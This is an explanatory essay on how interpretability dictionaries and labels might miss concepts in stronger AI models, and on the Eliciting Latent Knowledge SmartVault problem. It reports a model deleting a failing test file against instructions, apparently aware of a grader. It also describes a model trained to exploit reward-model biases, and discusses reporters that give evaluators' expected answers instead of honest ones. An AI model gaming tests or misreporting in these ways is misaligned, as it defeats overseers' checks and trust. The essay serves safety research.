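# Concepts in stronger AI models that interpretability vocabularies from weaker models lack

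## What an interpretability vocabulary is and what it could miss in a stronger model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text, performs a very long series of simple calculations and produces text. Researchers can read every number in those calculations, but the numbers have no labels explaining what they mean. In recent years researchers have started to compile long lists of patterns inside a model, each with a short description such as "mentions of tennis". An interpretability vocabulary is such a list, together with the tests that check its descriptions.

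The descriptions come from people or existing AI models, so they are limited to concepts those people or models already have. A more capable model might also use other concepts. The tools would then still produce familiar descriptions, and their output might not show that anything is missing. How serious this is depends on how researchers build the vocabulary.

### From activations to a list of entries

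A language model turns input words into output words by computing lists of numbers called activations. Each activation is the list computed at one layer (one stage of processing) for one piece of input, and it often has thousands of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account from Anthropic, compares activations to neural activity in a brain.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activation, which is a list of numbers. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The model's activation for this headline should reveal that the text is about tennis, that it mentions Novak Djokovic, that the event took place in England and that the victory was decisive. The usual hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction,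 a fixed list of numbers, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

A network has far more features than neurons (each neuron is one position in the list), so features have to share neurons. They can do this with little confusion because any one text involves only a few features. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and reading neurons one at a time gives muddled results.

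A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the muddle. It turns an activation x into a much longer list h in which nearly every number is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from h. In the standard form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, the encoder and the decoder are:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

The matrix E has one row for each entry in the list, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction for one entry, and together these directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁ as small as possible. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sum of the numbers in h times a constant λ, and it penalises using many entries at once. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number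 of the strongest entries. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of up to 262,000 entries, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

As a toy example of the mechanism, suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries: "tennis" with direction (1, 0), "England" with (0, 1) and "baking" with (−1, −1). The rows of E are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−½, −½), and both offsets are zero.

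| Input | Activation x | Entries h (tennis, England, baking) | Rebuilt x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimbledon headline | (2, 3) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Bread recipe | (−1, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| English scone recipe | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Something with no entry | (1, −1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Two numbers represent three features (tennis, England and baking). Tennis raises the first number and baking lowers it. The autoencoder reconstructs the headline and the bread recipe exactly. The scone recipe combines two parts England with one part baking, and because their directions partly cancel, the autoencoder fails to detect the baking.

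The most important case is the last row, where the model has a fourth feature, with direction (1, −1), that the dictionary lacks. The autoencoder returns "tennis" at strength 1, so anyone who reads only the labels will conclude that the text was about tennis. The only sign of the missing feature is the rebuilding error.

Researchers track that error, usually as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. This measure gives little warning that a dictionary lacks a feature. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries for four language models of around a billion parameters and reached an average explained variance of 0.83, so about a sixth of the variation is unexplained in ordinary use. Missing a rare feature barely changes the figure. If the fourth feature in the toy case appeared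 in one input out of ten thousand, missing it would add 0.0001 to the average squared error. Rare features are also the ones a dictionary is most likely to lack. Peng and colleagues derive, assuming that activations are sums of a few directions, that a dictionary learns the most common features first and adds rarer ones as it grows.

### How entries get labels

Training a dictionary produces unlabeled directions, and because there can be millions of them, language models now write most of the labels. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the much older GPT-2.

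*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical method for labelling dictionary entries. The researchers run 50,000 short fragments of web text through the model being studied and record how strongly the entry responds to each token (a word or piece of a word). They take the 20 fragments with the strongest responses, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask when the entry becomes active. GPT-4's answer becomes the label. To test the label, they give it to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five with strong responses and five chosen at random, and ask it to predict the entry's activation on each token.

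The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the entry. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Paulo and colleagues also found that labels written from only the strongest examples describe those examples accurately but fail on weaker activations. Testing the labels only on strong examples won't reveal this failure.

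The scores depend on the sample of examples and on which models write and score the labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the test text, the random sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label, and compared the effect with that of changing the type of autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, a small model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. The average scores stayed fairly steady, but the ten best-labelled entries on one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best on another. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the same kind of test on one model's most important entries gave 0.55, barely above the chance level of 0.5, when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model scored them. It gave 0.67 when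 the two models swapped roles.

Many entries never get a good label. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, whose explanation scored 0.8 or more. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, dictionary entries did clearly better than neurons, but Ognev and colleagues could keep only 4 to 10% of the labels for their ordinary dictionaries under a strict clarity threshold. These were small models, far behind the best systems of their day, so the lack of a good label is not by itself a sign of an exotic concept. Most such entries are probably blends of several things, or the labeller saw poor examples.

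### Why a labeller can only offer concepts it has

Network Dissection, an early method for image models, had this limit. It compared each neuron with Broden, a fixed collection of concepts that people had marked in images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, note that the method could not go beyond Broden's vocabulary. A neuron that responded to an unlisted concept was given the nearest listed label or none. Tests of this type are still in use. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, score entries by how well they match concepts that people have annotated.

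A language model that writes labels has more freedom because it can combine words. Paulo and colleagues give an example of a label that begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then specifies a return or a reversal. English has no single word for that, but the label still works. So the labeller is limited more by the patterns it can detect than by its words.

A labeller that has never encountered prime numbers could give an entry a wrong label that still scores well. If the entry is active on 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, the labeller might reasonably call it "odd numbers below 20". In a detection test on these eight numbers and eight random snippets of text, that label gets 15 out of 16 right, missing only 2. Including 9 and 15 in the test would reveal the error, but a tester has little reason to pick them without already suspecting that the entry is about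 primes. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of non-activating examples is one of the parts of their scoring that needs refinement. They also warn more generally that to explain an entry by the inputs that activate it, a labeller must approximate the computation that leads up to the entry, which may be hard when the model under study is highly capable.

Human labellers have the same trouble and may not know it. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six image models and rate their own confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2, but they were worst at pointing to where its features were active and agreed least about what those features meant. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe a general bias among researchers, who want to find human concepts in networks. For example, when OpenAI found a neuron in 2017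 that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, it became known as "the sentiment neuron", a name that hides any differences between what the neuron tracks and what people mean by sentiment.

### The worry as an argument

Put in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Interpretability tools describe a model's activations through a finite dictionary and its labels.
2. The labels, and the tests that check them, draw on concepts that people and existing models already have.
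3. A sufficiently stronger model represents some concepts that lie outside this stock, and uses them in ways that affect its behaviour.
4. When such a concept is active, the tools give no clear sign that their description is incomplete.
5. So people can end up with a description of a stronger model that looks complete and leaves out concepts that matter for what the model does.

Premise 1 is close to a description of the method. Premise 2 also holds, though labellers can combine old concepts into new descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long enough description might capture any concept, but argue that people cannot think or talk efficiently with paragraph-long descriptions.

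The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least direct support. Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since people by definition do not yet know how to do what they cannot do. This inference is too quick, because a system can outperform people without having concepts they lack. A pocket calculator, for example, beats everyone at long division with no concept that a schoolchild lacks. A stronger model might likewise use familiar concepts but combine more of them, faster. Particular cases are better evidence. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised top players and may have relied on a pattern that no human player had thought of. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* gives a different reason to expect "alien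 concepts": a model distils them from trillions of tokens of text and many kinds of training signal, so they can be more complex than anything people have had reason to name.

The evidence that stronger models have less interpretable features is mixed. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites the reviewers Bereska and Gavves, who see no principled reason why vocabulary entries should make sense to people and think they might make less sense as models grow. In the experiment by Colin and colleagues, all four newer general-purpose image models had less interpretable features than an older model of the same size. But across the models, the researchers found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark, though a sample of six models is thin evidence either way.

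Premise 4 is a matter of degree. Reconstruction error and poor label scores give some indication that the vocabulary has missed a concept, but whether it is clear enough depends on how the concept was missed.

### Two gaps and three failures

The phrase "concepts the vocabulary lacks" covers two gaps. The model-to-model gap is the set of concepts that a stronger model has but a weaker model's dictionary does not contain. The model-to-human gap is the set of concepts that a model has but people have no word or idea for. Hewitt and colleagues write this second gap as M − H, machine concepts minus human ones.

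Either gap can exist without the other. A stronger model may represent that someone is testing it where a weaker one does not, even though people already have words for this. Two models may also share a sensitivity to a statistical quirk of web text that no person has noticed. The weaker model's dictionary would then have an entry for the quirk, but no one could say what the entry meant. So a dictionary's failure on a stronger model does not show that the model has concepts beyond human understanding. Success with people, such as teaching them a machine's concept, does not show that a dictionary would transfer to a stronger model either. Ontology mismatch, the formal problem where two sets of concepts have no simple translation, can arise across either gap.

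The tools can also miss a concept in different ways. The simplest is that the dictionary has no entry for it, as in the last row of the toy table. Two cases from Anthropic show this with concepts that people understand well. In the first, Anthropic examined a training episode of its model Claude Mythos Preview for the system card, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026. The model had instructions to fix five failing tests without modifying test files. Its fix broke another test, and it deleted that test's file. A separate tool, which turns activations into sentences, produced descriptions about a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading. The sparse autoencoder had an active entry for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. The sentence-writing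 tool can invent details, so this case is only suggestive.

The second case has a known right answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One such bias was a liking for chocolate in recipes. A dictionary trained on generic text had entries for individual biases, including that one, but none for the idea that connected them. Earlier work had succeeded with a dictionary trained on the same documents that had taught the model about these biases. The fix therefore depended on knowing which text to include, which someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know. In both cases the dictionary belonged to the model under study, or nearly so,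 and the concept had a name, so a missing entry alone is not evidence of either gap.

A wrong label is harder to spot. The entry exists and responds to the right inputs, but its description, such as "odd numbers below 20", is false, too narrow or out of date. A label goes out of date when researchers reuse it for a later model whose matching entry responds to something slightly different. People can also reject a label that works. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes teaching the model Gemma-3-4B an invented word that stood for terse, one-sentence answers, then asking it for synonyms. The model offered "lack". The researchers took this for a failure until they asked the model for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe and got a very terse recipe.

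The last kind of entry is the unnameable one, which responds consistently to something no labeller can describe. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that, besides neurons that mix many concepts, some might represent single concepts "that humans don't understand or have words for". Telling the two apart requires a test that doesn't use labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes one in which a language model sees five text examples and has to pick out the one that does not activate the entry. If it can, the other examples have something in common, whether or not anyone can name it. But the judging model will fail if it can't recognize what they share, so the test is better at finding concepts that are hard to put into words than concepts the judging model can't grasp at all.

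Missing entries, wrong labels and unnameable entries need different remedies. A larger dictionary or different training text may supply a missing entry but do nothing for a wrong label, which calls for harder tests. When an entry can't be named, someone has to learn the concept and perhaps coin a word for it.

### What researchers rebuild for each new model

Laboratories mostly make a new dictionary for each model, so the model-to-model gap is less severe than it would be if they reused an old one. Ognev and colleagues describe current practice as training a new autoencoder and describing its entries afresh for every model, and Anthropic likewise trained an autoencoder on a snapshot of Mythos Preview. A concept new in the stronger model therefore has a fair chance of getting an entry if it is common enough in the training text. Ognev and colleagues propose changing this practice by attaching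 new models to a frozen, already labelled dictionary.

The parts around the dictionary change more slowly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, used labelling models released well over a year before. That does no harm when the models under study are small and old, as they were there, but it can at the frontier, where the labeller can easily be weaker than the model it labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the sentence-writing tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on text summaries written by the older Opus 4.5, though later training rewarded the tool only for descriptions from which a second network could rebuild the activation.

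Lists of what to look for also persist. To monitor Mythos Preview during training, Anthropic picked out entries that matched concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the score of a task). The list could then grow only through entries that staff noticed in individual transcripts and added. When Ognev and colleagues searched their dictionary for higher-level concepts, they started from 13 families that papers from 2023 and 2024 had reported. This is a reasonable way to find known concepts, but an entry for an unknown one can go unexamined indefinitely, even in a new dictionary.

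Labellers, tests and lists lag behind the newest model, so they miss more when the step between models is larger. Suppose a company builds ten models, each slightly better than the one before. When the third arrives, the second can serve as its labeller and lacks only a few of its concepts. People can examine the few unfamiliar entries one by one and add what they learn to the tests and lists before the fourth arrives. If the company instead goes straight from the first model to the tenth, every available labeller is far behind and there are too many unfamiliar entries to examine. Some of these entries also make sense only in terms of others that nobody has had time to learn, as an entry for imaginary numbers would be hard to understand without knowing about negative numbers.

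A big jump in capability could cause a visible drop in label scores if the new model's dictionary has many entries that the labeling model can't name. But many entries already lack good labels, and the scores vary with the random sample, so only a large drop would stand out. People could also attribute the drop to changes in the model's design, its training text or the size of the dictionary. Wrong labels that pass their tests would cause no drop. The new model could label its own entries, so that the labeler no longer lags behind it, but people would then have to rely on the system they are trying to check.

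Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "large jump" in capabilities over its earlier models. The dictionary for Mythos Preview had no entry for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributed to the dictionary's size. Anthropic caught the omission because a second tool pointed to the concept, which was ordinary enough that people could already name it.

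## The SmartVault thought experiment: an AI whose model of the world lacks our concepts

In the Mythos Preview case, the dictionary had no entry for a concept people already had, that of a grader. In a worse case, the model itself would have nothing that corresponds neatly to a concept people rely on, so even a perfect dictionary of the model's features would have no entry for it. The best-known account of this case is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not show in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report it.

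### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with sensors, locks and other machinery. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. Part of the AI is a predictor, a network that uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video this model rates highly.

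However, this search selects plans that look good on camera. One plan might keep the thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. Both produce the same video and get the same rating. More cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. A guard who visits the room is in effect one more sensor, and a sophisticated enough plan could incapacitate the guard and forge the report.

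The predictor's internal calculations should still differ between the two plans. If a picture of the diamond covers the lens, the predictor has to represent that picture in some form to predict what the video will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output on the same network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

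"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. The reporter does not have to teach anyone a new concept, so its task differs from naming a dictionary entry for which people have no concept. The paper argues that this may be enough for safety, because in a future that is going well nobody should be in doubt about whether people are alive and healthy. But it accepts that an honest reporter could miss some kinds of manipulation. If tiny machines in someone's brain nudged a choice that people regard as random, the reporter could call the choice random, since people have no concept that separates the machines from ordinary chance. The paper expresses hope that other methods can deal with that kind of manipulation.

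### Two reporters with the same score

Training the reporter requires questions with known answers. People could get these by having a weak AI run the vault, so that they can follow everything it does and label each case. They would then hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases also answers honestly in hard ones.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and each arrow shows that one variable directly influences another. Each node has probabilities for its values given the nodes that point to it, so evidence about one node can change the probabilities of others.

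The two nets can describe the same room with different nodes. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a node for every point in space, recording what is at that point. Two quite different reporters could then answer questions about the diamond:

- The direct translator computes the human nodes from the predictor's nodes. Here it finds the points that contain diamond and checks which of the human options they fall under.
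- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" look like this:

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lock stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
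| The thief hangs a crooked picture over the lens | Obvious fake | No | No | No |
| The thief tampers with the camera undetectably | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) or none |

Only the first three cases belong in a careful training set, and both reporters score perfectly on them. The reporters differ in the last case, the one that matters, which people can't label correctly. If a few such cases enter training with wrong labels, they favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they expect that care can make them rare and because the two reporters score equally well even when every label is right.

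Researchers still design training methods around this distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one that varies the reliability of a language model's evaluator during training and tells the model how reliable the evaluator is. The method is meant to make the model answer, once deployed, as if an ideal evaluator were judging it.

### How better labels lead to ontology mismatch

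Christiano and colleagues work by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for any possible world where it would fail. In several proposals, the builder tries to get better labels.

In one approach, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one that the observers never consider. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong, but one that imitates a person thorough enough to check all hundred gets it right. The second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that nobody knows.

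The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people about transistors. The breaker replies that this could be too slow. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their numbers to reduce prediction errors. This may be a much more efficient way to pick up a pattern than discovering it and explaining it to people. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may need far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Since the aim is a method that adds little to the cost of training the AI, people could run out of budget before they understand what the AI is using.

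Imitative generalization tries to close that gap by running the search on the human net itself. It has three parts:

1. Define a space of changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts people would make after adopting a given change.
3. Search for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.

Ideally, the search would add nodes for transistors without changing those for "diamond" and "robber". People with the improved net could then recognise the transistor attack and label it correctly, so a reporter that imitates the old human net would score worse.

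However, the best forecasts may come from a net that has no "diamond" node. People who adopted that net could predict the video very well but could not say whether the diamond is in the room, so they could label only the video itself. The search might also keep a node called "diamond" while changing what it stands for, which is worse if nobody notices. Labels that researchers reuse for a later model can change meaning in the same way.

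Christiano and colleagues call this failure ontology mismatch, and they call the task of matching the two nets ontology identification. They do not think the task is hopeless, and compare it to receiving the code that runs our universe, with a computer to run it on and a way to watch the result. Discovering the code might have taken tens of thousands of years, but working out which parts of it make up everyday objects might take only a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. They still want a procedure that can recognise the right match for any net, because without one, a search for a plausible match may return the human simulator.

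The underlying idea appeared ten years earlier in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which considered an agent whose goal refers to things in its own model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, a robot with the goal of guarding a chair would have this problem if its new model contained only atoms. An ontological crisis is a mismatch between an agent's old and new models, while the SmartVault problem is a mismatch between an AI's model and people's. De Blanc suggested matching states of the two models that behave alike. Christiano and colleagues point out that this gives the wrong answer when a camera has been tampered with. To the person watching, a stolen diamond behind a perfect fake behaves just like a safe diamond, so the method would match it to "safe".

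### What kind of mismatch is likely

The simplest examples of a mismatch come from physics. People might think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people might use today's particle physics while the AI uses a theory of vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find these examples useful but don't expect this kind of mismatch in practice. They also think it would be comparatively easy to handle, because science is good at tracing how small parts make up familiar objects.

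The AI could instead use higher-level abstractions than people do. It might make long-term predictions about society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" identifies messy mismatches as by far the most worrying kind. In these, the AI's internal workings are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts at all. Rules about how to reason might be tangled up with beliefs about the world, or the model might track many correlations that form no hierarchy. The report cites as evidence that researchers in 2021 could recognise some of what happened inside language models but could not recognise much of the rest. It also considers it plausible that models mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find.

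Sparse autoencoders have since made many more features readable, so part of that confusion came from superposition rather than alien thinking. But the autoencoders still leave some of the variation in activations unexplained, and that remainder could contain messy structure. Some researchers expect less of this structure. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which most human concepts would translate reliably into a strong AI's ontology.

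Lacking a human concept is also different from having extra concepts that people lack. A stronger model could have thousands of extra concepts and still represent "diamond" in one clean direction. People might learn some of them, as grandmasters did with concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, but that would not help if the model had no counterpart for "diamond". A model could also lack "diamond" even if each of its own concepts, such as the position of an atom, were individually easy to explain.

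### When imitating people is cheaper than translating

If two reporters answer every training question equally well, developers can still try to favour one of them by penalising complexity. Training would then minimise

errors on labelled questions + λ × complexity,

where λ is a constant that sets the size of the penalty. Both reporters make no errors, so the less complex one wins. At first sight that is the direct translator. It needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the human simulator needs the entire human model, including how the concepts affect one another.

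But the simulator's size depends only on people, while the translator's size depends on the predictor. To use invented numbers, suppose the human model has 100 concepts and takes 10,000 parameters to write down, and the translator needs one parameter for every predictor node that goes into a concept.

| Predictor nodes per human concept | Translator for all 100 concepts | Translator for "diamond" only | Human simulator |
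|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

With 10 nodes per concept, the translator is a tenth the size of the simulator. At 100 nodes they are the same size, and beyond that the penalty favours the simulator. If the reporter only has to answer questions about the diamond, the two are the same size at 10,000 nodes per concept instead, because the simulator needs the whole human model even for a single question.

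Christiano and colleagues give a more exact version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are on in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain the counts with objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to store each object's cell pattern, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The human model grows more slowly, so the simulator is smaller than the translator once the objects are large enough.

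The argument assumes that the translation has no short description, which won't always be true. A real diamond contains a huge number of atoms, but they form a repeating pattern that takes a few lines to describe. Christiano and colleagues hope that the reporter can be short in a similar way. It would specify only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare and hard, and a search would find the function of the predictor's nodes that fits those facts. They could not show that this search would avoid the human simulator. They also concede that their physics example is unrealistic, because the physical world has only finitely many layers to translate through.

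Penalising computing time works better than penalising size, because the simulator has to infer causes from the video, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. Training can still favour the simulator if the training questions need only easy reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

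Developers could also reward a reporter for using only the early stages of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, while the simulator needs the finished video. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is not yet settled. A reporter rewarded for using only early stages can answer "safe" at that point and be wrong.

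Another idea is to compare answers across many situations. In one example, the vault actually stops the thief 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so people who see a safe diamond think the two explanations are equally likely. Some plans repeatedly access a certain part of the computer's memory, which raises the chance of tampering to 49%, though people don't know this. Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of real protection, while the human simulator still treats the two explanations as equally likely and reports about 25% for each.

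The simulator also almost never reports both at once, because either one is enough to explain the video. It puts the chance of both at 0.5%, whereas the chance would be 6% if the two were independent. People could look for suspicious patterns like this and penalise them. A more elaborate dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern, though it might need a lot of extra computation.

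### A limit on training by feedback

The tie between the two reporters is an instance of a more general limit, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026). They represent training as a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. One of their examples is an AI that has to say whether a piece of code is correct:

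- Y is the truth about the code.
- D is the AI's answer.
- E is the evaluator's best guess about Y.
- The reward is 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

An answer is honest if it is the most probable value of Y according to the AI's own model of the world, given what the AI observes. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. The AI and the developers use the same set of variables, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
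2. The reward depends only on things that the developers can observe.
3. The evaluator is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training method is indifferent between capable agents, meaning that it may produce any agent that answers optimally in the training situations.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's guess instead of an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, and the human simulator is a special case.

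The proof compares two goals, each with a reward of 1, for reporting the most probable value of Y and for matching E. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are optimal for both goals. An agent that tries to match E in every possible situation therefore gives training answers that are also optimal for reporting Y, and by the fourth assumption the training method may produce this agent. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake even though another answer is more probable under its own model.

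A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator, because an honest agent would lose reward whenever the evaluator was predictably wrong. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent's answer affects only its own reward. Random mistakes do less harm, because an agent that cannot predict them may still do best by being honest.

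The main theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It proves that training can produce a dishonest agent but doesn't give the probability. The proof relies heavily on the fourth assumption, which real training does not satisfy exactly because gradient descent finds some solutions much more readily than others. A method that penalises complexity or computing time also favours some solutions over others. The theorem therefore leaves open whether such a preference could reliably pick out honest agents. The invented numbers above show how a preference for simplicity could pick out a dishonest one.

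The theorem's first assumption also excludes ontology mismatch, so a model can learn to say what people expect even when all its concepts are familiar. Ontology mismatch adds to the difficulty because the honest answer then takes more computation. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable with no counterpart in the AI's model.

The theorem also applies when a weaker AI model, rather than a person, grades a stronger model's answers, because the stronger model may learn to reproduce the weaker model's judgements. These include the mistakes the weaker model makes because it lacks some concepts.

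### Reading the answer from inside the model

The theorem covers only training methods that depend on an agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on interpretability to future work, but methods that examine a model's internals have produced some encouraging results. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises experiments on "quirky" language models, which were trained to make systematic errors. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, could recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to locate relevant features, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and then alters the activations to get the model to express the knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive.

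These results show that models can represent correct answers that they don't give. But researchers can calculate a success rate only if they know the right answers, so the tests cover questions that people can check. The results are not evidence about undetectable tampering, where a probe for the truth and a probe for what people will believe would give different answers.

Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about single neurons. If one neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, people can read that neuron, but first they have to rule out that it tracks whether people will think the diamond is there. The two neurons would respond identically in every case that people can verify, so the label "diamond in the room" would pass a test such as detection for either one. To tell them apart, researchers would need to look at how the neuron relates to others, for example whether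 it depends on neurons that represent what the camera can see.

Finding "diamond" in the model is harder when it corresponds to a complicated function of thousands of neurons. If researchers search through enough complicated functions, they can find one that fits all their examples even if the model uses nothing like it. They still need a way to decide which function is a real translation, which is the original problem of ontology identification.

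The difficulty of the problem depends largely on the form of the translation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that the translation is linear, so a single matrix converts the strengths of the model's features into the strengths of human concepts. Someone with the right matrix could describe in human terms what the model represents about any event. Ordinary dictionaries already treat features as directions, which gives some hope that such a matrix exists. But a messy mismatch could mean that there isn't one.

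### Is the worst case worth studying?

The breaker wins this game by describing a single possible world in which a method fails, however unlikely that world is. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real AI reasons with one tidy Bayes net, but they say it would be strange for a method to fail on this simple system but succeed on messy real ones. They expect real systems to do something like Bayesian inference at least some of the time, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple settings they tried.

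A more serious objection is that the problem may never come up. A reporter trained on easy questions might also be honest on hard ones, or people might use weaker, safer AI systems to solve the problem before anyone builds a system with an alien ontology. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out either possibility, but they worry that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to find new ones. They also think a general solution may be easier to find than a practical one, because they can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

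Many machine learning researchers had raised the concern that theory of this kind gets poor feedback, since no experiment can show that it has gone wrong. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts this concern in general. It responds by considering only failures where the reporter is clearly wrong about something simple, and by requiring both sides of the game to be able to make their proposals precise on request.

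These replies justify some research on the worst case, but they don't show that the worst case is likely. The SmartVault thought experiment assumes a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours, so it isn't evidence that stronger models have concepts outside our vocabulary. It supports the worry that interpretability tools might give no clear sign of a problem, since a reporter can pass every check that people know how to make and still be wrong.

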